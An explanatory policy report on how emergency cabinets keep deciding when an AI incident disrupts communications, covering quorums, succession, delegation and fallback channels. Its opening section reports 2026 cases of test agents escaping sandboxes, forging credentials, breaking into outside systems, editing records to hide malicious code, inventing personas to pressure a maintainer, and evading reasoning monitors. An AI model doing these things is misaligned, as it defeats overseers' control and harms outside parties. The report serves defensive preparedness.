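# How emergency decision bodies keep working when information and communications fail

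## What an emergency decision body needs, and how an AI incident can take it away

An emergency decision body is a small group with authority to decide for a government when events move too fast for its ordinary procedures. It may be a crisis cabinet, a committee of ministers or, in the United States, a meeting of the "principals", the heads of the departments and agencies that deal with national security. Its members learn what has happened, choose what to do and send orders to the people who can carry them out, such as soldiers, police, hospital managers and power grid engineers.

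An emergency decision body needs four things. Its members must be able to reach one another, confirm who they are speaking to, and know enough about what is happening to make a decision. The people who carry out their orders must also receive them, recognise them as genuine and obey them. Losing any one of these can stop the body from working even if the others are intact. For example, a minister with perfect information cannot decide for the government if she cannot reach her colleagues, and a full cabinet's decisions have little effect if nobody believes its orders.

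An AI incident is harm or danger that an AI system causes, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, classifies loss of control as a type of malfunction. A crisis cabinet needs a separate category for it, because there may be no culprit to arrest or bargain with. An earthquake can cut telephone lines, and a hostile state can forge messages. An AI system that is good at software and at imitating people, and that runs on the same networks as the government, could disrupt communications and forge messages at the same time.

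### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models had entered or attacked real outside systems during security tests, exercises in which a model's task is to break into a practice target. The best-documented case is OpenAI's, and the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI ran its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. On 12 May an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps on its own) left a note for other agents in an internal service that stores software packages. The agents came to use the service as a message board, and by 26 May one had used it to reach the internet. One internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out. Security staff rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response did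 not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and the company connected the two events a day later. What happened before then should worry a government more than how the incident ended, because people at the company had known the fact that would have explained the July outage for over a month, but they were not in the room.

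Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reported three intrusions on 30 July and later a fourth, which dated from January but which its staff found only in August. In each case the test instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One model uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another mistook a real company for its fictional target and deleted records there. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three victims had not noticed the intrusions. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) describes a case at Meta, also after a configuration error.

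Google's Gemini entered the protected systems of three companies, Sinkewicz reported in September (*Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*, 2026). Each time, the model stopped once it had determined that the company was real. Google had known since July but made the cases public only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The software writer Simon Willison pointed out the delay and gave Google's reason for it, that the intrusions had done no harm (Willison, 2026).

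The case closest to government happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. The activity began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within an hour of it.

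No AI incident on the public record has yet disabled a government's crisis body, and none of these agents set out to do so. They were trying to pass tests, mostly with safety filters switched off, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The incidents show only that agents can get into systems without the owners noticing, and that the people responsible for the agents can take days or months to find out. Governments are even further removed. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that policymakers often learn of serious incidents only when companies choose to disclose them.

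### Four ways information fails

Information can fail to reach a decision body (loss), arrive altered (corruption), arrive in unmanageable volume (flooding), or come from a false sender (impersonation). These problems need separate names because a remedy for one can be useless against another, or make it worse.

Loss of communications is the most familiar failure. When the US National Security Agency's classified internal network went offline in November 2026, its users could tell that it was down. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes the outage as one of several that month, and the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) found no sign of hostile action. The remedy for this kind of loss is a backup line prepared in advance. A loss can also go unnoticed, as happened at OpenAI in July, because nobody misses a report they were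 not expecting. A backup line does not help in that case, but scheduling reports at fixed hours does, because people can then notice when one is missing.

An altered record gives no such warning. During the British tests an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, and when someone challenged it in the open, the agent edited its own earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone who came to the page afterwards would have found nothing odd. A second connection to the same page would have shown the same edited text, so a decision body needs a source that got its facts some other way. A separate program doesn't meet that condition if its evidence comes from the system under suspicion. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the worst one, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were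 simulated and the monitors accepted this.

Flooding can overwhelm a decision body even when every report is true. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered some 141,000 transcripts of model activity and missed the fourth case. Its wider search covered about 481 million, of which a first filter flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read. Claude reviewed them, so a model from the family under investigation did much of the sifting. Anthropic had weeks, and nobody was working against it. A cabinet might have an hour, while agents write plausible false reports faster than staff can discard them. Extra communication lines make flooding worse because each one brings in more to read. Sorting helps, as does a short list of people whose reports go straight to the decision-makers.

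In impersonation, the message arrives promptly and is easy to read, but the sender's identity is false. The same British agent invented several people online and used them to press the software project's real maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. The parties can guard against impersonation by arranging in advance a proof of identity that an impostor cannot supply. Where that proof is stored matters. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the internal service's signing key, the secret used to certify its users' identities, and forged administrator credentials that passed the machine's checks.

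The maintainer's refusal also bears on the fourth need. If a stranger called a telephone engineer from an unfamiliar number, claimed to speak for the cabinet, and demanded that she shut down half the network, she would also be right to refuse, even if the caller were genuine. Caution that stops an impostor will also delay a real order unless the real order comes with something an impostor couldn't supply. One failure can also lead to another. When a body loses its usual line and switches to whatever still works, its members are less used to each other's habits on the new channel, and impersonation is easier. An adversary who understood this might cut the usual line to force that switch.

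### Two older bodies of practice

Governments have long planned for the loss of their leaders. Continuity of government is planning that keeps lawful authority and essential functions going through a disaster or attack. It took its modern form in the Cold War, when one bomb could have killed a whole cabinet. Its tools include lists of successors, alternate sites, and practices such as keeping one US cabinet member away from the Capitol while the president addresses Congress. An emergency body can borrow much of this unchanged, because a minister whom nobody can reach raises almost the same legal problem as a dead one, except that the unreachable minister may return with different orders. The plans fit less well where they assume physical destruction, which is visible and stays in one place. Moving to a bunker gets a cabinet away from bomb damage in the capital, but hostile software inside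 a cloud provider or telephone company still affects the bunker if it buys service from the same firm.

Nuclear command and control comprises the people, procedures and links by which leaders receive warning of attack and give or withhold nuclear orders. No other field has worked so hard on how a leader can trust a warning and how an officer can trust an order, with only about half an hour between an intercontinental missile's launch and its arrival. Its designers had to guard against genuine orders failing and false orders succeeding, and an emergency body faces both dangers. But a missile launch happens at a particular moment, satellites and ground radars can each detect the missile independently, and the leader then chooses among options that planners wrote long before. The activity of OpenAI's agents built up over weeks, with no comparable starting moment. When it caused the July outage,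 OpenAI opened a security incident, blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and let the tests resume, while the leaders of that response still did not know that the agents had a message board. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because early action can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave a society exposed. Nuclear practice is little help with this, because leaders who receive a missile warning learn within minutes whether it was real.

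### What the published plans cover

Plans for AI emergencies existed before 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considered how the US federal government could respond to three scenarios: loss of control, theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and use of a public model to make biological weapons. It recommended hotlines staffed by people able to recognise an AI emergency, regular drills, a unit to alert national security advisers, and a fast way to notify other countries. In the loss-of-control scenario, the government had 48 hours to halt the system's development, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and convene AI and national security experts. The paper did not specify how the experts would confer.

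A year later the research institute RAND published a plan on loss of control alone, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. This is a basic gap for a decision body, because it leaves open what event would cause its members to be called together. The plan's main recommendations include escalation protocols and exercises at AI companies, protected channels for employees who want to raise an alarm, and closer coordination between companies, AI institutes and government departments. RAND has also simulated principals' meetings. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends stronger links among the agencies that would respond, tabletop exercises with industry, and a review after each incident.

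Nearly all of this moves information towards the government or between agencies. None of the headline recommendations from RAND or CNAS covers the decision-makers' own telephones. The international proposals come a little closer. Chatham House, the London policy institute, urges governments to set up diplomatic back-channels and networks of technical experts before a crisis. These would link governments to each other, but would presumably still need a working line at each end.

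The omission is defensible if an AI plan can rely on the secure telephones and continuity plans, some of them secret, that governments already have, but it is doubtful that these suit the new threat. China has taken this approach publicly. Its National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats the country's existing emergency system as a foundation for the new risk. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* warns that Australia could fall back on cyber-crisis arrangements that match neither the threats nor the people who would have to respond. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control. Decision-makers' communications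 would be in question at that point.

Governments have to weigh spending on such lines against everything else they might buy to reduce AI risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers two criteria for choosing among preparations when nobody can predict the crisis: value across many possible futures, and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. A tested way for about twenty people to find, recognise and hear one another does well on both, because it would also be useful in a flood and costs very little compared with a laboratory or a computing centre.

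### A body of seven seats

In a fictional country, the emergency decision body has seven seats. The prime minister chairs it, and the other members are the defence minister, the interior minister, the foreign minister, the minister for energy and communications, the head of the intelligence service and the attorney general. Each seat has a holder and two deputies, so 21 people could in principle be called on. They normally talk by mobile phone and on a video service hosted by a commercial cloud company. They have a secure room in the capital and an alternate site an hour's drive away, and the status displays at both depend on the same company.

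One morning a cloud company tells the government that AI agents are running on thousands of accounts that it cannot match to any customer. By the afternoon, engineers at the largest telephone company have found similar agents in the software that routes calls. Nobody knows whether the agents came from criminals, a foreign state or a company's test. Electricity, water and hospitals are working. The companies could shut down the affected systems, but that would also cut off the emergency number and most card payments.

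At four o'clock the prime minister calls the body together. The defence minister doesn't answer the phone. One of the interior minister's deputies gets a call in the minister's voice saying the meeting has moved to tomorrow. The display in the secure room shows every telephone exchange in the country working normally, but a mayor in the north has sent a driver to report that his town has had no service since noon. The duty officers have 6,000 unread messages about the agents, many of them detailed and some contradictory. The prime minister has ordered the telephone company to isolate its northern exchanges, and the company has not acknowledged the order. Each of these problems could be the agents' work or an ordinary failure.

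## Settling in advance who may decide when members cannot be reached

At ten past four, the fictional country's defence minister still has not answered. Her colleagues may continue without her only if a rule written before the crisis allows it. The rule has to set how many seats must be filled for a valid meeting, who may fill an empty seat and after how long, what an official who can reach nobody may do alone, and when all of the body's work passes to people elsewhere. The attorney general could try to improvise these provisions that afternoon, but by then everyone would know which minister each option favoured.

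### How many seats make a valid meeting

A quorum is the smallest number of filled seats that can take a valid decision. Suppose the country sets it at four of the seven, and that on a bad day each holder can be reached with probability 0.6, independently of the others. (The 0.6 is illustrative; nobody has measured it.) If only the seven holders may sit, the chance of reaching at least four is 0.71 (0.290 for exactly four, 0.261 for five, 0.131 for six and 0.028 for all seven), so on almost three bad days in ten the body could not lawfully decide anything.

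Deputies greatly improve this. A seat with a holder and two deputies is empty only when all three are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. At least four seats are then filled 99.95% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other quorums.

| Quorum, of seven seats | Holders only | One deputy per seat | Two deputies per seat | Seats counted twice before two rival bodies can form |
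|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.4% | 99.8% | 99.998% | 0 |
| 4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 99.95% | 1 |
| 5 | 42.0% | 91.3% | 99.2% | 3 |

These figures are too optimistic, because the body's 21 people all use the same mobile networks and the same cloud company. If a single fault has a 0.2 probability of cutting off everybody, and each person's 0.6 chance of being reached applies only when that fault does not occur, a quorum of four forms about 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9995). More deputies cannot raise it above 80%. With one deputy per seat the figure would be 79%, so the second deputy adds about one percentage point. Halving the chance of the shared fault would add about ten percentage points.

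Requiring one particular person to take part has a similar effect. If a decision counts only when the prime minister is present in person, the body can act at most 60% of the time, however many other members answer. The chair therefore needs deputies too.

### Preventing two rival bodies

A quorum of three can produce conflicting valid orders, although it looks attractive in the table. Suppose a communications cut leaves three ministers in the secure room in the capital and three at the alternate site, with no contact between them. The first group orders the telephone company to isolate its northern exchanges, and the second orders it to keep them open. Both orders are valid under a quorum of three, so the company has no lawful way to choose between them.

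A quorum of more than half the filled seats prevents two groups that are cut off from each other from both making decisions. With seven seats filled, the quorum is four, and two groups of four would need eight members. Each group can check for a quorum by counting its own members, so a group of three knows it may not decide even if it cannot reach the others.

A majority quorum prevents two rival bodies from forming only if no seat is counted twice, and deputies make double counting easy. Suppose a body has seven seats and a quorum of four. The energy minister is in the capital with three colleagues. Her deputy is at the alternate site with the other three ministers, cannot reach her, and concludes in good faith that the seat is now his. Each site then has four filled seats, enough for a quorum. In general, with *n* seats and a quorum of *q*, two rival bodies can form once 2*q* − *n* seats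 have an occupant in both places. With seven seats, that is one seat for a quorum of four and three for a quorum of five. If every seat has two deputies, raising the quorum to five lowers the chance of reaching a quorum by less than one percentage point.

This remedy is also incomplete. A prudent government might well send all its deputies to the alternate site while the ministers stay in the capital, and then each seat would have two occupants and a quorum could form at both sites. The complete remedy is to apply the majority rule within each seat as well, so that a seat counts only where two of its three people are in contact and agree who sits. Since three people cannot form two separate pairs, no seat could then count in both places. However, the chance of reaching at least two of the three is only 64.8%, and the chance of a quorum of four drops from 99.95% to about 80%. It therefore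 seems sensible to apply this rule only to decisions that the body could not later reverse.

### Who takes over a seat

An order of succession is the list of who takes over a post when its holder is dead, incapacitated or unreachable. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates continuity planning across the US executive branch, sets the minimum rules for executive agencies in its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024). Under Annex A.2, agencies must write their lists before any disruption, keep copies at every alternate site, and state the criteria for starting a succession and how staff will learn of it. Each list must contain at least three positions. FEMA asks for positions rather than names so that a list stays correct when people change jobs. The heads of the most important departments must include, "when possible", at least one successor who is geographically distant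 from them and from the other successors.

The fictional country has two deputies per seat, where FEMA would want three successors. By the arithmetic above, a third deputy would raise the chance of a quorum only from 99.95% to about 99.999%, so adding one hardly matters. Keeping deputies apart matters more, because it protects against faults that would affect several of them at once. FEMA's rule is about geographic distance, which suits floods and bombs. In an AI incident, it helps more if deputies use different suppliers, such as different telephone companies.

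Someone also has to identify the person who holds each position. FEMA's minimum for the roster of emergency staff is a name, an office number and a government mobile number, but an AI incident could well disable both phone lines. If the roster also listed staff members' addresses, a driver could still go to their homes.

Even a good list of successors can leave officials unsure who is in charge, as happened in the United States on 30 March 1981. President Reagan was shot at 2.27 in the afternoon and was soon under anaesthetic. Vice President Bush, whom Reagan had put in charge of crisis management six days earlier over the objections of Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, was in Texas on an aircraft with poor secure communications. At about a quarter past four Haig told reporters, "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House". He had also described the secretary of state as third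 in line, after the president and vice president, although by law the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate come before the secretary of state.

Haig later said he had meant only that he was running the White House until Bush landed, which is a fair reading of his words. But the people in the Situation Room were also disputing who could give orders to the armed forces, which the law of presidential succession does not cover. The chain of military command runs from the president to the secretary of defence, then Caspar Weinberger. Weinberger had raised the readiness of some bomber crews, but Haig told the press that there had been no change in alert. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, taped much of the discussion, including an argument between Haig and Weinberger over their authority. White House lawyers had prepared papers to transfer power to Bush, but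 nobody signed them. Bush reached the White House at about seven.

The United States had a clear order of succession that day, but it had not agreed what to do if the vice president was alive and well yet hard to reach. It also had not named a deputy chair for the meeting, and Haig stepped into that role. An emergency body can settle who presides in the chair's absence with one line in advance, provided the line makes clear that presiding over the meeting does not confer the absent person's other powers.

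### How long a silence must last

A deputy can step in only after somebody decides that the holder is unreachable. FEMA requires agencies to have criteria for this but sets no waiting time in its succession rules. The Vacancies Reform Act, the US statute on acting officials that FEMA tells agencies to follow, covers an officer who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job. Lawyers should settle in advance whether a minister whose phone has been dead for forty minutes is "unable". The nearest figure in FEMA's staffing rules is the 12 hours agencies have to account for their emergency staff after activating a plan. That limit is more suitable for a hurricane than for a cabinet that must decide within an hour.

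If a deputy can take over only after a member has been unreachable for a long time, the body may lack a quorum in the meantime. A short waiting period replaces members who are only briefly out of contact, such as those in a lift, and makes it more common for a member and a deputy to both hold the same seat. It also gives an adversary some control over the membership. If the period is ten minutes, for example, anyone who can jam a minister's telephone for that long can have her replaced by a deputy they might prefer.

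The body can avoid much of this because the length of silence matters only when it is short of a quorum. If five holders are already talking, the two empty seats can wait an hour without harm, but if only three are, a shorter period should apply. The country's rules might set the period at thirty minutes ordinarily and ten minutes for a meeting that could not otherwise decide in time. The period would run from the first failed call that the duty officer logs, and end only after she has tried a second kind of channel.

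The unreachable minister can apply the same rule herself because she knows the period. If she has been unable to reach the body for thirty minutes, she stops giving orders as a member of it, and her deputy starts at thirty-five. They can do this without exchanging messages as long as their watches roughly agree. Engineers who keep copies of a database on several machines use the same method, called a lease, which is a right that lapses at a set time unless its holder renews it.

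A lease works only if the minister knows she is cut off, and this weakness matters more in an AI incident than in a flood. If an impostor has drawn her into a fake video meeting, she will think it is real and see no reason to stop. The interior ministry's deputy has a related problem that afternoon. The caller who used the minister's voice to postpone the meeting until tomorrow has left a seat empty although no line was cut, and to people in the secure room it looks like an ordinary absence.

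At a quarter past five the defence minister rings in, forty minutes after her deputy took her seat. The deputy has voted to leave the exchanges connected, and the minister would have voted against it. The rules should let the vote stand. The minister takes back her seat before the next item, once the deputy has briefed her and the duty officer has noted the time, and she may then ask the body to reverse the decision. If her return cancelled the deputy's votes, every decision would be provisional until the last missing minister returned, and engineers could not safely act on any of them. An impostor imitating her voice could also cancel the afternoon's decisions with one call. Any orders she gave to the army after her half-hour limit expired have no force, but staff must still trace them because somebody may have obeyed.

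### Authority to act alone

An advance delegation authorizes a named person beforehand to act if stated conditions hold. Unlike a successor, who joins the body and votes, a delegate acts without it. Delegation is therefore the only one of these arrangements that still works when the person in a position to act can reach nobody.

In Annex A.3, FEMA requires a written delegation to state the exact authority delegated and any exceptions, whether the delegate may pass it on, what circumstances start and end it, how people will learn that it has taken effect, how long it lasts, and any other limits. Agency lawyers must help to draft it. FEMA prefers to attach delegations to job titles, but accepts that some, such as authority to spend money or classify documents, must go to individuals with particular training. Agencies must tell officials in writing who might assume authority. These rules are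 sound, but they do not settle the harder question of which powers a government should delegate.

Governments have faced that choice even over nuclear weapons. In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved an authorisation for senior US commanders to use them if an attack left no time for a decision by the president or anyone empowered to act for him, and by the end of 1959 the Pentagon had sent the commanders detailed instructions. A surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut his communications, and if nobody else could order a response, the country would be unable to retaliate. Delegation gave an enemy less reason to attempt such an attack.

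In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that under the instructions Eisenhower had left, a commander who could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Such instructions also became outdated. By 1968 the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or could not be found, regardless of which country had attacked. Lyndon Johnson approved a narrower version that October, two presidential elections after Eisenhower's first authorisation. The public did not know about these instructions for decades, so if a commander had ever used one, people would have learned of the rule at the same time as its consequences.

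British practice gives the delegate less to decide. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one to be kept in a safe on each of the navy's ballistic missile submarines. The commander opens his letter only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government, and that neither the prime minister nor the deputies whom the prime minister chose for nuclear decisions are alive to give an order. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using his own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread, so the instructions lapse with that prime minister's term.

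The commander relies largely on silence as evidence that the government is gone. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is reasonable for a nuclear attack, since very little else would silence every channel for days. But an AI incident could take a broadcaster off the air and block a government's messages while every minister was unharmed. If silence alone can trigger a delegation, an adversary can trigger it by causing silence, so a delegate in an AI incident also needs some positive evidence of the danger.

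The case for delegation in an AI emergency is strongest for people who run equipment. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute shut down their test runs within an hour of the first alert, and needing a minister's approval would probably have taken longer. An engineer who can see hostile agents rewriting call-routing software should not have to leave it running because the cabinet's phones depend on the same software. Eisenhower's argument about deterrence also applies, because an attacker gains less by cutting the body's communications if the people running the equipment can act anyway.

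Giving more people the power to act also raises the chance of a wrong or unlawful act. If ten officials could each shut down part of the network, and each had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one would is 9.6%. Requiring them to act in five fixed pairs reduces it to about 0.05%, if their errors are independent. They may not be, because one convincing forged report could fool both members of a pair. A pair also cannot act if its members cannot reach each other.

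How much authority to delegate depends on whether the act can be undone and how quickly harm would follow without it. Eisenhower's commanders might have had only minutes to act. The 2026 incidents built up over days or weeks. If they are any guide, a government will usually have time to gather four ministers in a room. That supports letting operators take quick, reversible steps while the body keeps decisions with lasting effects, such as wiping systems or using force. The argument would be weaker in a fast-moving incident, which nobody can rule out.

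In the fictional country, such a delegation might let the telephone regulator's chief engineer, acting with one colleague, isolate up to three exchanges for 12 hours. Their own staff on site would have to have seen the tampering, and the two would have to have tried and failed for thirty minutes to reach the chair and two other seats by two kinds of channel. They could not pass the power on. They would have to keep the emergency number working by other means, write down what they did and why, and report at the first chance.

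Each of these limits can fail in its own way. A narrow trigger keeps the power from being used in other situations, but planners write triggers for the crisis they expect. If the agents attack the billing system instead, the engineers have no authority to act, and they must either do nothing or break the rule. They also have to rely on evidence that the incident may have corrupted when they judge whether the trigger has been met.

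An expiry date stops a temporary power from becoming permanent. But the power may expire while the engineers are still isolated, and the exchanges must then come back on with the agents still in them, unless the rule allows one renewal. Expiry also does not undo any harm the power has caused, such as deaths caused by a hospital having no working telephone.

Ratification is a later vote by the proper body to approve or reject what the delegate did. It gives the delegate a reason to be careful and gives the public somebody to hold responsible. However, it cannot reverse the act, and ministers may feel bound to approve whatever has already happened. Fear of a hostile vote may also make an honest engineer hesitate when she should act. Promising legal protection to anyone who acts in good faith within the written terms would reduce that hesitation. The promise has to be public beforehand if she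 is to rely on it, and publishing the existence of the delegation would also make the act easier for other people to accept.

### Moving the whole job elsewhere

Devolution is the transfer of a body's functions to other staff at another place. A government needs it when too few people are left to fill its positions, or when those who remain cannot work. FEMA requires each agency, in Annex D.3, to plan for handing command and responsibility for its essential functions to a team at a distant site that the incident has not affected. The team must be working as soon as possible and no later than 12 hours after the plan starts, and must be able to continue for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. An agency may use the team temporarily while its own staff travel to an alternate site. It may also hand over only some functions, or divide them among several sites.

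The Department of Energy's *Continuity Programs* (2026), an order approved in August, requires headquarters offices to prepare for such a transfer. They must sign a written agreement with the receiving partner on what it will take over, share their analyses of how each function works and the relevant contracts and records, and help train the team. Without this preparation, the partner would have the authority but little idea how to use it.

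In the fictional country, a transfer that the prime minister ordered at four in the afternoon could meet FEMA's standard even if it were not ready until four the next morning. Partial devolution looks more useful in the first hours, because a regional team could take over hospitals and fuel supplies while the holders of the seven seats keep the decision about the agents. FEMA's condition that the site be "unaffected by the incident" is also harder to check than it would be after an earthquake. A devolution team that used the capital's cloud company would be affected by the same incident.

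A devolution team has staff, records and a legal basis for giving orders, which makes it the most complete rival body a government could create. From a distance, it cannot tell whether nobody is left in the capital or the lines are down. An explicit handover avoids this problem, and the lease is the best substitute when nobody can send one. Under the lease, the body in the capital must stop acting if it has been cut off from the devolution site and the ministries for a stated time. The site takes over only after that time and a margin have passed. A functioning cabinet might therefore have to stand down because its telephones failed. Governments that would refuse this rule should give the devolution team only tasks, such as paying pensions, that cause harm if nobody does them but little harm if two teams do.

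### Whether the US rules still apply

FEMA issued its directive in August 2024 under Presidential Policy Directive 40 of 2016, and presidential continuity policy has been unsettled since. A White House order of 19 January 2025, the last full day of Joe Biden's presidency, refers to a new memorandum on national continuity policy, dated the same day. Two months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave Donald Trump's national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review all national continuity policies, including the new memorandum, and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. No outcome appears to be public.

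The same order called for a resilience strategy within 90 days, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June 2026, about a year late. It promotes "distributed command, control, operations, and coordination" across U.S. regions, which fits well with out-of-area successors and devolution, but it contains no rules on either.

The best public evidence that the 2024 rules survive is the energy order, which the Department of Energy approved on 5 August 2026. It lists FEMA's directive and the 2016 policy among the continuity documents "currently in circulation", and requires headquarters offices to comply with the directive. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the order also cites a 1990 directive on the security of government communications that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) had already rescinded in June.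 The review has probably not changed the rules on succession, delegation and devolution that agencies must follow. It may have changed classified instructions for the president and the principals. Such changes would matter more to an emergency decision body and would not appear in any of these documents.

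## Building communication channels that do not fail together

Before replacing a silent minister, the fictional country's duty officer must try a second kind of channel. Her government has only mobile phones and a commercial video service, and that afternoon the agents are in the systems behind both. The decision body needs fallback channels, which it keeps for when the usual one fails or its members stop trusting it. Buying them is easy, but it is harder to make sure that whatever breaks the usual channel does not also break them.

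### Four levels

Military signallers plan communications in four levels, called PACE for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. FEMA adopts the scheme in Annex B.2 of its continuity directive. The primary channel is the one people use every day, such as the public telephone network or the internet. The alternate is another common method that suits the job less well, such as a mobile phone, and staff often monitor both at once. A contingency channel, such as a satellite phone, works but is slower, more expensive or more awkward to use. The emergency channel is a last resort with long delays or high costs, and FEMA gives the example of a mobile radio system. A caller who cannot get through on one level moves down to the next.

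Both people have to switch to the backup channel at the same time. If a minister changes to her satellite phone while the duty officer is still redialling her mobile, neither reaches the other. FEMA warns that the receiver rarely monitors a contingency channel unless the parties have arranged it, and satellite phones are often left switched off in a drawer. A simple timetable solves this. Once anyone calls the body together, every member could switch on the satellite phone for the first five minutes of each quarter-hour. Hourly windows would be too infrequent, because the country's rules let a deputy take over a member's seat after thirty minutes without contact.

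The annex requires agencies to train everyone who operates essential equipment in the four-level method. They must keep at least one card for the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service at every primary and alternate site, and issue one to each member of their continuity staff. The card carries a PIN that gives the holder's calls priority on landline and long-distance networks. A related service gives priority to calls from registered mobile phones, and agencies must test both regularly. Agencies must also register the circuits that support their essential functions before any outage, so that telephone companies restore those circuits first.

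Priority calling helps when too many people are calling at once, as they do after an earthquake, but not when the network is down. In the fictional country, a priority call would pass through the same routing software as other calls. A mix of cellular, satellite, landline and high-frequency radio would protect an agency better, but FEMA only recommends it. The annex also doesn't require an agency to check that its four levels are independent. FEMA's examples for the top two levels, the public telephone network and a mobile phone, often depend on the same company's central equipment. A separate White House directive, D-16-1, sets minimum equipment for some headquarters and alternate sites and may be stricter.

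### What each channel can carry

The realistic options differ enormously in how much they carry. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Channel | Capacity | Delay | What an intruder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure video | Millions of bits a second; faces, maps, documents | Under a second | Control of the server or of one participant's device |
| Mobile phone with priority | About 12,000 bits a second for voice, plus texts | Seconds to connect | A foothold in the telephone company's core |
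| Satellite phone | About 2,400 bits a second; one voice | Up to a second or so in each exchange | Access to the operator's network, or a receiver if the encryption is weak |
| High-frequency (HF) radio | From 75 to a few thousand bits a second; voice in good conditions | Seconds, after minutes of finding a usable frequency | An ordinary receiver if the traffic is unencrypted; a transmitter to jam it |
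| Courier | Anything that fits in a bag | Travel time in each direction | To stop, bribe or replace the courier |
| Meeting in one room | Everything | Travel time, once | A device that somebody carries in |

Video is the best channel for a hard decision because members can look at the same map and see who is hesitating. But it needs the most equipment, and an intruder on the server would hear the whole meeting. End-to-end encryption prevents that, but it doesn't help if someone invites the wrong person. In March 2025, Donald Trump's national security adviser mistakenly added a magazine editor to a group on the encrypted app Signal where senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen.

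The weak point of mobile phones is the network's core, the central computers that connect calls and record who rang whom. In 2024, US investigators found that Chinese state hackers, whom they call Salt Typhoon, had entered at least nine telephone companies and collected some calls and texts of senior political figures. The phones kept working normally, so their users had no reason to stop using them.

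Satellite phones avoid the local masts and exchanges, but they still depend on the operator's network. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. A satellite phone calling an ordinary mobile number also depends on the mobile network it was meant to replace. Every seat therefore needs a satellite phone, and the members need each other's satellite numbers on paper. If each of the seven phones independently has a 70% chance of being charged, outdoors and working, the body can reach at least four seats 87% of the time.

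HF radio is the oldest electronic option on the list. Its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can cross a country or an ocean without relay equipment in between, so no company's failure would stop it. But it is very slow. At 75 bits a second, a 100-word order of about 600 characters takes 64 seconds to send, and the 6,000 unread messages facing the duty officers, at the same length, would take more than four days. The slow speed helps somewhat when false reports are the problem, because nobody can flood the body with messages, but someone at the far end must choose what to send. HF also needs an aerial, frequencies that suit the hour and the season, and an operator who has practised.

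Couriers and meetings need only roads and fuel. With the alternate site an hour's drive away, a courier needs two hours to deliver a question and return with the answer. That is too slow for an argument but fast enough to deliver a signed order or a box of logs. Four members who are already in the capital should walk to the same room. Meeting in person almost completely solves the problem of recognising one another, but it puts several members in one building.

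### How shared faults change the odds

If three channels each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three also need the same login service, which fails one time in twenty, the chance of losing them all rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about fifty times higher. The chance is still 5.0% if the one-in-ten figure already includes login failures.

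As with extra deputies, adding a fourth channel as good as the others but behind the same login would hardly help, since the chance of all channels failing together stays at 5.0%. A channel that needs no login would cut that chance to 1.3%, even if it failed one time in four. Money is therefore better spent on a crude independent link than on improving the main one, at least until the shared fault becomes rare.

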